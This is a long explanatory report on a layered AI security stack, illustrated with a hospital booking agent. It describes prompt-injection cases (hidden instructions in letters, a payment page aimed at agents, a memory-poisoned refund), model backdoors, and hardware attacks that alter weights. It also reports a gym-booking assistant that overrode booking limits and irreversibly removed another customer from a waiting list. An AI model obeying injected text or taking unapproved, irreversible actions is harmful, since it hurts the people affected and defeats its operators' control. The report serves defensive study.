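# The Layered AI Security Stack: Hardware, Trusted Execution, Signed Models, Guardrails, Defensive Agents and Governance

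## What an AI system consists of and what has to be protected

An AI security stack is a set of controls arranged in layers around a machine learning system, from the chips it runs on to the rules its owner must obey. Ordinary computer security is also layered. A bank, for example, uses locked server rooms, passwords, encryption and auditors so that an intruder who gets past one may be stopped by another. AI systems need all of these controls. Unlike older systems, they also contain a model whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, and a growing number let that model send messages or change records. Engineers have therefore added controls such as chips that hide a computation from the machine's operator, signatures on model files, and filters on the text that enters and leaves a model.

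A hospital might use an AI system to work through a backlog of referral letters from family doctors. It downloads a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, from a public hub where developers share models, and it rents processors from a cloud company to run the model. It then builds an agent, a program that lets the model choose actions and has other software carry them out. The agent reads each letter and books the patient an appointment. Little of this system belongs to the hospital, because others trained the model and own the processors, and the letters come from outside.

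### From training to the GPU

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a formula that combines them with an input to produce an output. The weights are set by training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a typical training sequence for a language model. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of good answers written by people. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a second model, trained on people's comparisons between answers, scores the output, and training adjusts the weights towards higher scores. One estimate cited in the catalogue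 is that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, which is too much text for people to vet by hand.

Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access over the internet. The hospital's model is open-weight, so anyone can download the file. The hospital therefore never has to send the letters to the developer, but it is responsible for protecting the model.

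The hospital first has to know that the file it downloaded is the one the developer released. It can check this with two cryptographic tools, a digest and a digital signature. A digest is a short fingerprint that a mathematical function computes from a file. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest whatever the file's size. The digest changes if any byte of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. A digital signature ties the digest to the developer, who signs it with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature, but not to forge one. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model behaves well.

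The hospital then places the model in its registry, which it uses to track versions, approve models and deliver them to the machines that run them. On the rented machine, an inference engine, the software that runs the model, loads the weights into the memory of a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many multiplications at once. Frameworks, libraries and drivers sit between the engine and the chip. The cloud company's own software runs beneath them and can divide one physical machine among several customers. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey paper), Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) judge it infeasible to verify code bases of this size.

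### One request, followed through

A clerk types "book the new cardiology referrals". The request reaches a gateway, which checks who the clerk is and limits how many requests one person can make. The application then builds a prompt from the hospital's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request and the text of a letter. All three become a single sequence of tokens. The engine runs the sequence through the model, gets a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats.

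The model only outputs text, so it cannot book anything itself. The prompt lists tools, such as a booking function that takes a patient number, a clinic and a date, and gives a fixed format for calling them. When the model outputs a line in that format, ordinary software outside the model calls the booking system, using credentials that the hospital issued to the agent. The reply goes back into the prompt and the cycle starts again. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in another *SoK*, describe this as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses.

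A trust boundary is a line where a system checks data or commands before accepting them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw one where outside content enters the prompt and another where the model's output leaves for the tools. At the second, they treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. They also count the weights and the system prompt as part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a given guarantee to hold. These views are compatible, because tampering with the weights would ruin the system, but even sound weights can produce a bad booking if the letter is bad enough. The hospital has a further boundary between itself and the cloud company, because the letters pass through memory on a machine that the company controls.

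### The assets

Security engineers try to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of whatever they protect. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read it, integrity means that nobody changes it without authority, and availability means that it can be used when needed. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI by these three properties and add a fourth category, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner placed on the model's output. The three properties apply to the hospital as follows.

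| Asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody copies a private model. An open-weight model has no secret to keep until the hospital fine-tunes it on its own letters | The numbers on the GPU are the ones the hospital approved | The model loads, even if the hub has since removed it |
| Training data | Nobody recovers private records, from the data or from the model | Nobody plants examples that change the model's behaviour | The developer can return to the data to retrain or investigate |
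| Prompts and outputs | Only the staff concerned can read letters and summaries | The text that reaches the model is the text the doctor wrote | Answers arrive in time, even under a flood of requests |
| The agent's authority to act | Nobody else obtains its passwords and access tokens | The agent uses its powers only for what the hospital granted | The agent can book when it should, and the hospital can withdraw its powers at once |
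| Logs | Outsiders cannot read the patient details they contain | Entries show who really did what, and nobody erases them | The records exist when an investigator asks for them |

Prompts can leak from ordinary parts of a system. *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, a 2026 paper on language models run on personal computers, considers text that stays in memory after the model answers, copies on the local disk, and one client recovering another's conversation. None of these leaks requires control of the operating system, and an ordinary program running under the same user account may be enough. Similar leaks may be possible on a hospital server, which differs from a home computer but also has memory, disks and several clients.

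The agent's authority is the newest item on the list and probably the most tempting to attackers. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five sister agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical case. A company lets an agent approve purchases and grants it broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy, a component that has more power than the attacker and is tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. The log is misleading even though nobody has tampered with it, because every entry carries the agent's own trusted identity and looks normal.

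*Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, lists audit logs and the integrity of tool results among the assets to protect, along with files and credentials. Logs also put confidentiality at risk. An investigator wants the full prompt and output, but a hospital that keeps them stores a second copy of every referral letter the system processes.

### The adversaries

An outside attacker, who has no account, can flood the gateway, look for bugs in it or steal a token. A malicious user has an account and can type to the model directly, perhaps to get it to reveal another patient's details. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put both in one class, but the hospital has reason to separate them because it knows its users by name and can dismiss them.

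An attacker can plant instructions in a document without any contact with the system that will read it. For example, someone could hide a sentence in a referral letter, in white type on a white page, saying that the patient is urgent and must have the first free slot. If the agent obeys, this is prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. It is called indirect when the text arrives inside a document or web page. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint each searched the public web and found such text. Some of it was pranks, but one page carried complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents able to pay. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, though no total is given.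 Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The searches show that people are attempting indirect prompt injection, but they don't show how often it works.

Every other part of the system runs on the cloud operator's machines. Banerjee and colleagues rank attackers by four levels of access: remote use of the software, privileged control of it (such as a cloud administrator has), the ability to run commands that observe or disturb the hardware, and physical possession. A dishonest administrator starts at the second level, one above an outside attacker. The chip's manufacturer could plant a flaw in the chip before selling it.

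Insiders and suppliers work from positions the hospital chose to trust. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. With suppliers, the defence depends on who the attacker is. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) distinguishes an outsider who poisons a model, someone who redistributes altered weights under the original name, an employee of the developer with access to the training pipeline, and the developer itself. A signature check detects the redistributor's altered weights, provided the hospital has the right public key. It does not protect against a malicious developer, whose signature on a harmful model would be valid.

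The remaining component is the agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had used to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The account describes no attacker, only an agent acting on its user's request. This is a single second-hand case, but a similar agent at a clinic could remove a patient from a waiting list. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Referral letters are sensitive, so the hospital is already going against that advice, even without an attack.

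### Why ordinary software security does not suffice

Much of existing security practice still applies to AI. The agencies want organisations to handle AI within the security frameworks they already have, since an AI system runs on software, hardware and networks like any other. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities* and maintain that older practices alone cannot fully address the threats from frontier systems. They disclose that several of them work for companies that sell AI security, but their claim follows from how models work and does not depend on their word.

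Model weights cannot be read the way code can. A reviewer who suspects a program of sending patient data abroad can search for the line that does it, but a weights file holds billions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. An earlier, narrower concern was that some model file formats could carry code that ran as soon as the file loaded, and the industry responded with formats that hold only numbers. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) disputes the reassurance many people took from this, because a file can be safe to load and still contain a model trained to behave maliciously. More training does not reliably remove that behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off, survived a later user's fine-tuning or additional safety training. The hospital could test its model on ten thousand letters and still miss a backdoor if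 none of them contained the trigger phrase.

A language model also does not reliably separate instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He agrees about the cause but objects that the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. A programmer can send the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model offers no such separation. The system prompt, the user's request and a letter the model is asked to read all arrive as one run of tokens, which the model processes in the same way to predict the next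 token.

Developers can mark the letter as data or train the model to give the system prompt priority. Such measures make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that none will ever fully prevent one, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". By his reasoning, the hospital should assume the worst case, in which whoever wrote the letter can use the agent's tools. That person could then reach the whole appointment book if the agent's credentials give access to it.

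### Six layers

An attack can spread from one part of the system to another. Banerjee and colleagues construct an example in which an injected prompt triggers a bug in a software library. The bug makes the machine repeatedly access neighbouring rows of memory, which flips bits in the stored weights, and the model begins to give wrong answers. A text filter could act only on the injected prompt, and a signature checked at download would not detect weights altered afterwards.

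A layer is a group of controls that act at one place in the system and provide the same kind of guarantee. Layer boundaries differ between published maps. The six layers below cover the hospital's system, from the chip to the laws that apply to it.

| Layer | Question it answers | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Is this chip genuine, and did it start with the software its maker approved? | Are the rented GPUs what the cloud company claims? |
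| Trusted execution | Can the machine's operator read or alter the model and the data during use? | Can a cloud administrator read the referral letters? |
| Secure MLOps (the routines for training, storing and updating models) | Which model is this, where did it come from, and has anyone changed it? | Is the file on the server the one the developer released? |
| Runtime guardrails | Should this input reach the model, and should this output leave it? | Does the letter contain a hidden instruction? |
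| Defensive agents | Where is the system weak or under attack, and what will repair or contain it? | Who notices a strange run of bookings at 3 a.m., and stops it? |
| Governance, with its policy engines (software that permits or denies actions by explicit rules) | What may the system do, who answers for it, and what evidence shows that the rules held? | May the agent cancel another patient's appointment? |

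## What counts as a layer, and how published maps of the stack differ

Published maps of AI security divide systems into five or seven layers, and they sometimes use the same name for different things. A hospital that buys "model security" from a supplier needs to know which one it is getting.

Controls belong to the same layer only if they act in the same place and give the same kind of guarantee. The filter that checks a referral letter before it reaches the model and the filter that checks the model's answer belong to one layer, because both act on text entering or leaving the model and both give assurance that the text looks harmless. The signature check on the weights belongs to a different layer, because it acts on a file and shows who released it.

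### Controls, stages and products

A control is a single measure, such as one of those filters. If the hospital installed ten filters from ten companies, it would still have one layer. The extra filters might catch more hidden instructions, but they wouldn't help the hospital verify who released the weights.

A lifecycle stage is a period of time. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) follows data from collection through preprocessing, training and use to deletion. Protection against tampering spans several stages, because the developer signs the weights at release and the hospital checks them at download and again when it loads them. Secure MLOps is the layer most like a stage, but it counts as a layer because its controls act on the stored model file and concern the model's identity and origin.

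A product category follows what companies sell. Cisco (2026) describes a laboratory build of a complete AI platform in which one product, AI Defense, attacks a model with test prompts before release and inspects live prompts and answers afterwards. In the same build, the runtime security layer needs three tools: Cilium controls which programs may communicate over the network, Hubble records the connections, and Tetragon monitors what each program does inside the operating system's kernel. Cisco uses all three because a hijacked program could write a malicious file to disk and exit without sending anything over the network, and only Tetragon would record that.

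Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sets a stricter test. Two parts of a system are separate layers only if defenders cannot detect an attack on one by inspecting the other, and cannot use the controls of one on the other. Chu then derives a result. Suppose a defence reads only the data of one layer, an attack changes only the data of another, and the two kinds of data do not overlap. The defence receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place, so

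P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, but the assumption that the data do not overlap is doubtful. A hidden instruction appears in both the letter and the prompt, and also in the agent's memory if the agent stores it. Chu's table places five of its fifteen classes of defence, including input and output filtering, at two layers each. A weaker version of the result is still useful, because no control can detect a change in data it never reads.

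Governance and defensive agents fit the definition loosely because both draw on the whole system. Chu has the same difficulty with governance and compares it to a network's management plane, the separate channel engineers use to monitor and configure all the equipment. Both layers sit outside the path that a request takes.

### Foundations and barriers

Engineers use "layer" in two senses. It can mean a foundation that the layers above it rely on, so their guarantees fail if it fails. It can also mean a barrier that should hold when the other layers fail.

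The foundation sense is familiar from networking, where the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) model divides communication into seven layers, each using the services of the one below. Chu takes OSI as a model, as do Walden and Lynch in *The AI Tech Stack*, a 2025 primer for policymakers from the Paladin Global Institute. The barrier sense is used in defence in depth, which sets up several barriers so that an attack must pass all of them.

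Cisco uses both senses of "layer". Its engineers had to build from the bottom up, starting with the network, and they installed AI Defense last because it needs the network and GPU software. Cisco also draws five nested trust boundaries and says a hijacked program would have to cross all five to send data to the internet.

One part of the build combines two senses of "layer", barrier and foundation. AI Defense inspects prompts at a gateway that all the applications share. Cilium's network rules let an application send one type of request to that gateway and block it from reaching the models directly. Without those rules, a hijacked application could bypass AI Defense by calling a model directly. AI Defense is therefore a barrier against malicious prompts, but it depends on the network rules as a foundation. Counting the two as independent barriers would overestimate their combined protection.

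### Three hard cases

**Identity management** covers who may log in and what they may do. Arora and Hastings make it a separate layer, with controls that range from multi-factor authentication to separation of duties. Cisco spreads it over at least three layers: the application authenticates users, the platform beneath it (Red Hat OpenShift) limits what accounts can do, and Cilium gives each program an identity based on its labels. At the hospital, the gateway checks the clerk, the booking system checks the agent's credentials, and the cloud company checks its own administrators. Because the same guarantee appears in several layers, identity management is better treated as a foundation for them than as a separate layer. A stolen administrator account could undo controls in all of them.

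**Encryption at rest** makes stored data unreadable without a key. Walden and Lynch put encryption in the data layer. Arora and Hastings list storage protection under infrastructure and confidentiality under data, so encryption at rest could go in either. It is a single control because it acts only at the disk and guards only against someone taking or copying what is stored there. The machine has to decrypt the weights and letters before the model can use them, and encryption at rest does not protect the decrypted copies. It also does not protect against the cloud company if the company holds the key.

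**Safety training** teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Chu lists it as a defence of the foundation model, the trained model at the base of an agent, and notes that it fails against unfamiliar inputs and text an attacker has optimised mathematically. It acts at one place, the weights, but it isn't separate from the model it protects. The same weights process the letter and produce the refusal, so an attack that misleads the model may defeat the training too. Chu also cites research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, so the hospital could weaken its own model by tuning it on referral letters. Safety training is best seen as a property of the model. It can reduce successful attacks, but the other layers should not rely on it.

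### From principles to maps

Early descriptions of AI security did not have layers in this sense. Google published its Secure AI Framework in June 2023 with six elements: extend existing security to AI, bring AI into threat detection, automate defences, make controls consistent across platforms, adapt them through faster feedback, and judge risks in their business context. These are instructions to an organisation rather than locations in a machine. In July 2024, Google, OpenAI, Cisco and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body for shared guidance. Google extended the framework to agents in October 2025 and gave its map of risks to the coalition.

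OpenAI's proposals of May 2024 were closer to the hardware. To stop thieves from copying its weights, the company called for trusted computing on AI chips, isolation between networks and customers, better physical security in data centres, audits specific to AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and redundancy backed by research. The list reflects the priorities of a developer that keeps its weights secret. The hospital downloaded public weights, so it is concerned first with their integrity.

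OpenAI presented these measures as a research agenda, with no test that a buyer could apply, and later work has taken them up unevenly. Cisco's August 2026 description lists hardware attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what software it loaded, among the controls of its compute layer, but its summary of what it validated includes no test of attestation. In April 2026, Chu still listed using trusted execution environments to attest to an agent's actions as a future direction, and called adapting them to language models a significant engineering challenge.

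### Four maps compared

Walden and Lynch add applications and governance to the "AI triad" of algorithms, computing power and data, which Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University set out in 2020. Arora and Hastings call their seven layers the Multilayer Agentic AI Security framework (MAAIS). The table shows how each map would treat the hospital's hidden instruction.

| Map | Layers | Where a hidden instruction in a letter belongs | What the map leaves out |
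|---|---|---|---|
| Walden and Lynch | Data; model; infrastructure; application; governance | Application | A test for what makes a layer; trusted execution; signed models |
| Arora and Hastings (MAAIS) | Infrastructure; data; model; agent execution and control; accountability and trustworthiness; user and access management; monitoring and audit | Model, with agent execution limiting the damage | Trials of the controls against real attacks |
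| Chu | Foundation model; cognitive (planning); memory; tool execution; coordination between agents; ecosystem (outside tools, packages and models); governance | Tool execution | Physical security of hardware; deliberate misuse of AI by people |
| Cisco | Network; compute; Kubernetes (the system that runs and manages the programs); runtime security; AI protection; AI runtime; AI application | AI protection | A governance layer |

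Where a map places prompt injection matters because it suggests the remedy. Walden and Lynch treat it as an application problem and recommend cleaning the input and monitoring continuously. Chu blames agents that treat whatever a tool returns as authoritative, so the recommended defence combines separating instructions from data, filtering what tools return, isolating the tools, and asking a person to confirm any action that cannot be undone. A hospital that followed only Walden and Lynch's map could end up with a good filter but an agent that still had access to the whole appointment book.

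None of the four maps gives trusted execution a layer, although the hospital's letters pass through memory that a cloud company controls. Cisco's platform runs on the customer's premises, so the customer is also the operator. Arora and Hastings name secure hardware as an infrastructure control but do not explain what makes it secure. Walden and Lynch point out that cloud providers already offer robust security practices. These may help against outsiders, but the customer must still trust the provider.

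The maps also differ in their purposes and in the evidence behind them. Walden and Lynch, who both worked in the US Office of the National Cyber Director, drew on earlier descriptions of the AI stack, many from companies such as Intel, IBM and Microsoft. Paladin Capital Group, an investment firm, hosts the primer, and the institute's mission includes investing in technologies. The primer presents security as a competitive advantage and standards written by industry as preferable to "rigid regulation". An investor in security technology would benefit if policymakers agreed, so that preference needs independent support, though the division into five layers depends on it much less.

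Arora and Hastings write for corporate security chiefs, and their layers resemble the teams of a large security department. To validate the framework, they matched its layers to twelve attack tactics from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They list at least one layer against every tactic, but this shows only that the framework has a category for each problem. They list the model layer against just one tactic, defence evasion, so the exercise provides little information about attacks on the model itself.

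Cisco fills most of its layers with its own products, including those of its subsidiaries Isovalent and Splunk, and with products from partners such as NVIDIA and Red Hat. Chu declares no competing interests. The survey is biased towards published research because its search largely excluded company security advisories and hacker conference talks.

### Seven cells without a published defence

Chu reviewed 116 papers and sorted them into a grid of 28 cells, which crosses the seven layers with four classes of delay between planting an attack and the resulting harm. Immediate attacks do harm within one call to the model. Attacks in the second class act later in the same session, and those in the third are stored in the agent's memory and act in a later session. The fourth class is not tied to sessions and includes gradual drift in an agent's behaviour and backdoors that lie dormant in the weights.

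In a hypothetical example of the third class, a customer sends a support agent a receipt with an instruction in tiny text to remember that one person's refunds above $500 need no verification. The agent stores this and replies normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The log of each session looks routine, so a control that examines one session at a time would miss the connection between the note and the refund.

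The surveyed papers contain no defence for seven of the 28 cells. Three of the seven cover attacks on the foundation model, at every delay longer than a single call. Two cover the ecosystem, one for attacks across sessions and one for attacks not tied to any session. The other two cover attacks not tied to any session, one on tool execution and one on coordination between agents.

The count of seven undefended cells may not be exact. Chu sorted the papers alone and claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell. In one passage of the survey, Chu lists only four undefended cells. In another, Chu reports documented attacks in three of the seven, but the survey's table of papers has entries in six. Chu also recommends measures against dormant backdoors in the foundation model, including checking the model's origin and examining its weights, although the grid shows no defence there.

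A filled cell is not strong evidence either, because it records only a claim that a class of defence covers that cell. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant, so there was no common way to compare the defences. The broader pattern is more reliable than the count of seven. Chu made 63 assignments to immediate attacks but only 18 to the class with no link to sessions, though a paper could fall into several cells.

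### What Cisco had built, and what it had planned

Cisco's build in Atlanta has ten servers in two clusters, with 16 GPUs serving five models. One cluster runs the applications and their models. The other runs AI Defense, so that the models that inspect prompts do not compete for GPU memory with the models that answer them. In the August 2026 version, three of the five trust boundaries were in place.

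| Boundary, from the outside in | Main control | State |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise edge | Firewall | Planned; the firewall is in the rack but not configured |
| Perimeter of the AI platform | Traffic rules at the edge of its network | Planned; a temporary bypass is in place |
| Cluster | OpenShift's permissions and admission checks | Deployed |
| Namespace (a group of related programs) | Cilium rules that block traffic unless a rule allows it | Deployed; tests with forbidden traffic still to come |
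| Individual program | Cilium identities, Tetragon and AI Defense | Deployed; some evidence still to come |

The claim that a hijacked program must cross five boundaries therefore describes the design; in the build, the program would meet only three. Cilium helps enforce the two innermost boundaries, and Hubble's record of connections comes from Cilium's handling of the traffic, so a serious fault in Cilium could weaken both boundaries and the record an investigator would need. Cisco has not yet recorded a test showing that Cilium blocks forbidden traffic between programs.

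Cisco ran only a few tests of AI Defense, its own product. It reports failures as well as passes, which makes the passes more credible, but results for individual cases cannot show how often an attacker would succeed. The product blocked prompt injections at both of its entry points and stopped an unsafe answer on the way out. It caught data shaped like a US social security number but missed a password and a string shaped like an access key, because none of the active detectors covered credentials. This type of installation did not support tests in which an attacker adapts over several turns of conversation.

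The most relevant gap for the hospital is that AI Defense inspects the user's prompt at the gateway, before the system adds any retrieved documents. A poisoned document therefore reaches the model uninspected, leaving only the check on the answer. If the hospital's agent fetched referral letters in the same way, the filter would inspect the clerk's request but not the letter. Cisco lists inspection after retrieval as future work.

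## Hardware: roots of trust and chips built for machine learning

Cisco's software filters and network rules can't be relied on if the machine beneath them runs altered code. Cisco had the servers in its own laboratory, but the hospital rents its GPUs from a company that may keep them in another country. The hospital therefore has to rely on evidence the chips produce about how the machine started.

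### How a machine records its own start

A program that checks other software could itself be corrupt, and so could any program that checks it. Engineers end this regress with a root of trust, a component, usually built into silicon, that they assume is correct and use as the starting point for other checks. A server's root of trust typically consists of code in read-only memory, a secret key and a protected place to store results. Some of these parts may sit in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. GPUs and other accelerators (chips that speed up one kind of work) can have their own roots of trust.

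Measured boot uses the root of trust to record which software ran:

1. The manufacturer burns a private signing key into the chip. NVIDIA does this in its Blackwell GPUs and says that it never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host machine.
2. When the power comes on, the processor runs the code in read-only memory. This code computes a digest of the first piece of firmware (the software built into a device), stores the digest and starts the firmware.
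3. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then does it for the operating system.
4. Later, a checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the stored record together with that number, and the checker compares the record with the one that approved software would produce. This exchange is remote attestation.

The record sits in a register that no program can overwrite. A program can only extend it, by the rule

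R_new = H(R_old ‖ d),

where R_old is the register's present value, d is the digest of the next program, ‖ joins the two, and H is a function such as SHA-256. Suppose the approved firmware, bootloader and operating system have digests a, b and c, and the register starts at 0. A normal start leaves it at H(H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b) ‖ c). If an attacker has replaced the bootloader with one whose digest is x, the register already holds H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ x) when the malicious bootloader begins to run. That bootloader can supply false digests for everything after it, but it cannot remove x. Nor can the attacker feasibly find an input that brings the register back to the approved value. The scheme does fail if the very first code is corrupt, because that code could record a in place of the true digest.

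Secure boot builds a similar chain, but each stage checks the digital signature on the next and stops the boot if the signature is invalid. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so a machine with malicious firmware starts as usual, and the hospital finds out only if someone reads the record. However, secure boot may accept last year's firmware despite a publicly known vulnerability, because the maker's signature on it is still valid. A measured record would identify the exact version, and the hospital could then decline to send letters to that machine.

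Many systems use both secure and measured boot. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a controller in which a TPM validates the bootloader, operating system and application in turn, and only modules with valid signatures may run. Its formal security proof excludes hardware attacks and assumes that the root of trust is sound. Both kinds of boot also cover only startup, so an attacker could alter a server's memory months later without changing the boot record.

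### What is different about an AI server

An AI server does much of its work on chips other than the CPU, the main processor that runs most of the important software on an ordinary server. Several of these other chips run their own firmware.

The GPU has a control processor with its own firmware, so a clean record from the CPU does not show what the GPU is running. NVIDIA's checking service therefore compares evidence from both with a list of known-good values. Outsiders can verify only part of the design, so customers have to trust NVIDIA about much of the firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) uses scattered documents to piece together how the GPU's security system works. The researchers could modify and test the driver's kernel module, the system's only open-source component, but had to make reasoned guesses about some of the rest. They reported weaknesses to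 NVIDIA.

A large model may not fit on one GPU. The engine then splits the weights across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over fast direct links as they produce each token. An attacker who could alter that traffic could change the model's output without touching the weights. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and B300 servers can encrypt the links among up to eight GPUs.

Administrators manage such servers through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that works even when the server is off. It can install firmware, which makes it very useful to an intruder. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's attack team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and built nine working exploits. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware and hardware security, describes flaws that would let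 a remote attacker plant a lasting backdoor in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers. Through it, the attacker could control all the software on the server, including the models.

Many AI servers also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network processor that takes over traffic and storage work from the CPU. NVIDIA isolates its BlueField DPU from the host so that security software on the DPU does not depend on the host's operating system. The DPU still has a fast connection to the rest of the machine, which matters in the demonstration described below.

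Customers who share a cloud machine are called tenants, and an attacker can try to rent space on the same machine as a chosen victim. Banerjee and colleagues list several techniques for such an attacker, including slowing the victim down by competing for resources, inferring secrets from timing, and getting past the boundary between tenants. The hospital can avoid sharing by renting whole machines, though it will pay more.

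Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers, belonging to about 300 organisations, that exposed NVIDIA's monitoring tool to the internet without a login. Hundreds ran a version that an attacker could crash, which would have left operators without information on their GPUs and might have slowed the jobs running on them. NVIDIA has released a fix. Neither secure nor measured boot would have prevented the exposure, because the tool was genuine but badly configured.

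### Fast chips and secure chips

Advertisements for AI chips are mostly about speed. Security depends on different features, and a buyer has to ask about them separately.

| Part | Features that make it fast | Features that make it secure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Circuits that multiply many low-precision numbers at once | A fused signing key; signature checks on firmware |
| Memory | High bandwidth, which keeps the multipliers supplied | Error correction; limits on which devices may read or write it |
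| Links between accelerators | Direct transfers that bypass the CPU | Encryption of the traffic |
| DPU | Network work taken off the CPU | Isolation from the host; monitoring from outside it |

The two sets of features can conflict. Encryption slows transfers between the CPU and GPU, which NVIDIA names as one cause of lost performance in its protected mode. Direct memory access saves time but gives a compromised device a path to the model.

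Some cloud companies design their own accelerators, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. For security, it matters who produces the attestation evidence. When the hospital rents an NVIDIA GPU from a cloud company, NVIDIA has made the chip, fused a key into it, and offers a service that checks the chip's report. A dishonest cloud administrator would have to defeat hardware that another company built. With an in-house accelerator, the cloud company designs the chip, writes the firmware and operates the machine. Unless it brings in an outsider, it also decides which firmware counts as good. Its attestation could still expose a rogue employee or an intruder, but it offers the hospital little protection against the company as a whole.

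In-house design has an advantage too, since one company can design the chip, server and management software to work together and has fewer suppliers to trust. But outsiders find the result harder to judge, because in-house accelerators mostly stay in their owners' data centres, whereas a researcher can buy a GPU and attack it in a lab. If an in-house chip has few published flaws, the reason may just be that few people have been able to examine it.

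### When a few bits change

The attack that Banerjee and colleagues constructed relies on bit flips caused by Rowhammer, an effect in which repeatedly reading one memory row disturbs the charges that store bits in neighboring rows. According to Eclypsium, researchers used Rowhammer to flip bits on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU in an attack called GPUHammer, and showed that well-chosen flips in a model's weights can cut its accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

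So few bits can do so much harm because of the way computers store weights. A common 16-bit format has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that encode a number e, and ten fraction bits that encode a number f. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024).

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, which is 01110 in binary, and f = 0. If the lowest fraction bit flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005, which would hardly affect the model. If the highest exponent bit flips, e becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. It can then dominate every sum it enters, and the error spreads through the rest of the calculation.

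The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU and find a bit that flips where a suitable weight is stored. The A6000 is a workstation card, and most large data-centre GPUs use another type of memory, so the result does not necessarily apply to them. Error-correcting memory adds protection by storing extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flip, though this reduces speed or capacity somewhat. Banerjee and colleagues list bypassing error correction among an attacker's techniques, so it is not a complete defence.

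The hospital's staff would notice on the first morning if a model had less than 1% accuracy, but a model that kept working and gave bad advice on one subject would be harder to discover.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

Eclypsium published a demonstration of such an attack on 29 October 2026. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's announcement, presents the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. The fullest press account is *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a CNN story on Scripps News.

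The attack works only if the attacker can reach the server's DPU or BMC over a network and someone has disabled certain security settings. Once in control of the DPU, the attacker uses direct memory access, which lets a device read and write a computer's memory without involving the CPU. They can change code and data in memory, including a model's weights, while the model is running. The researchers said this takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing. In one case, they greatly raised the probability a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

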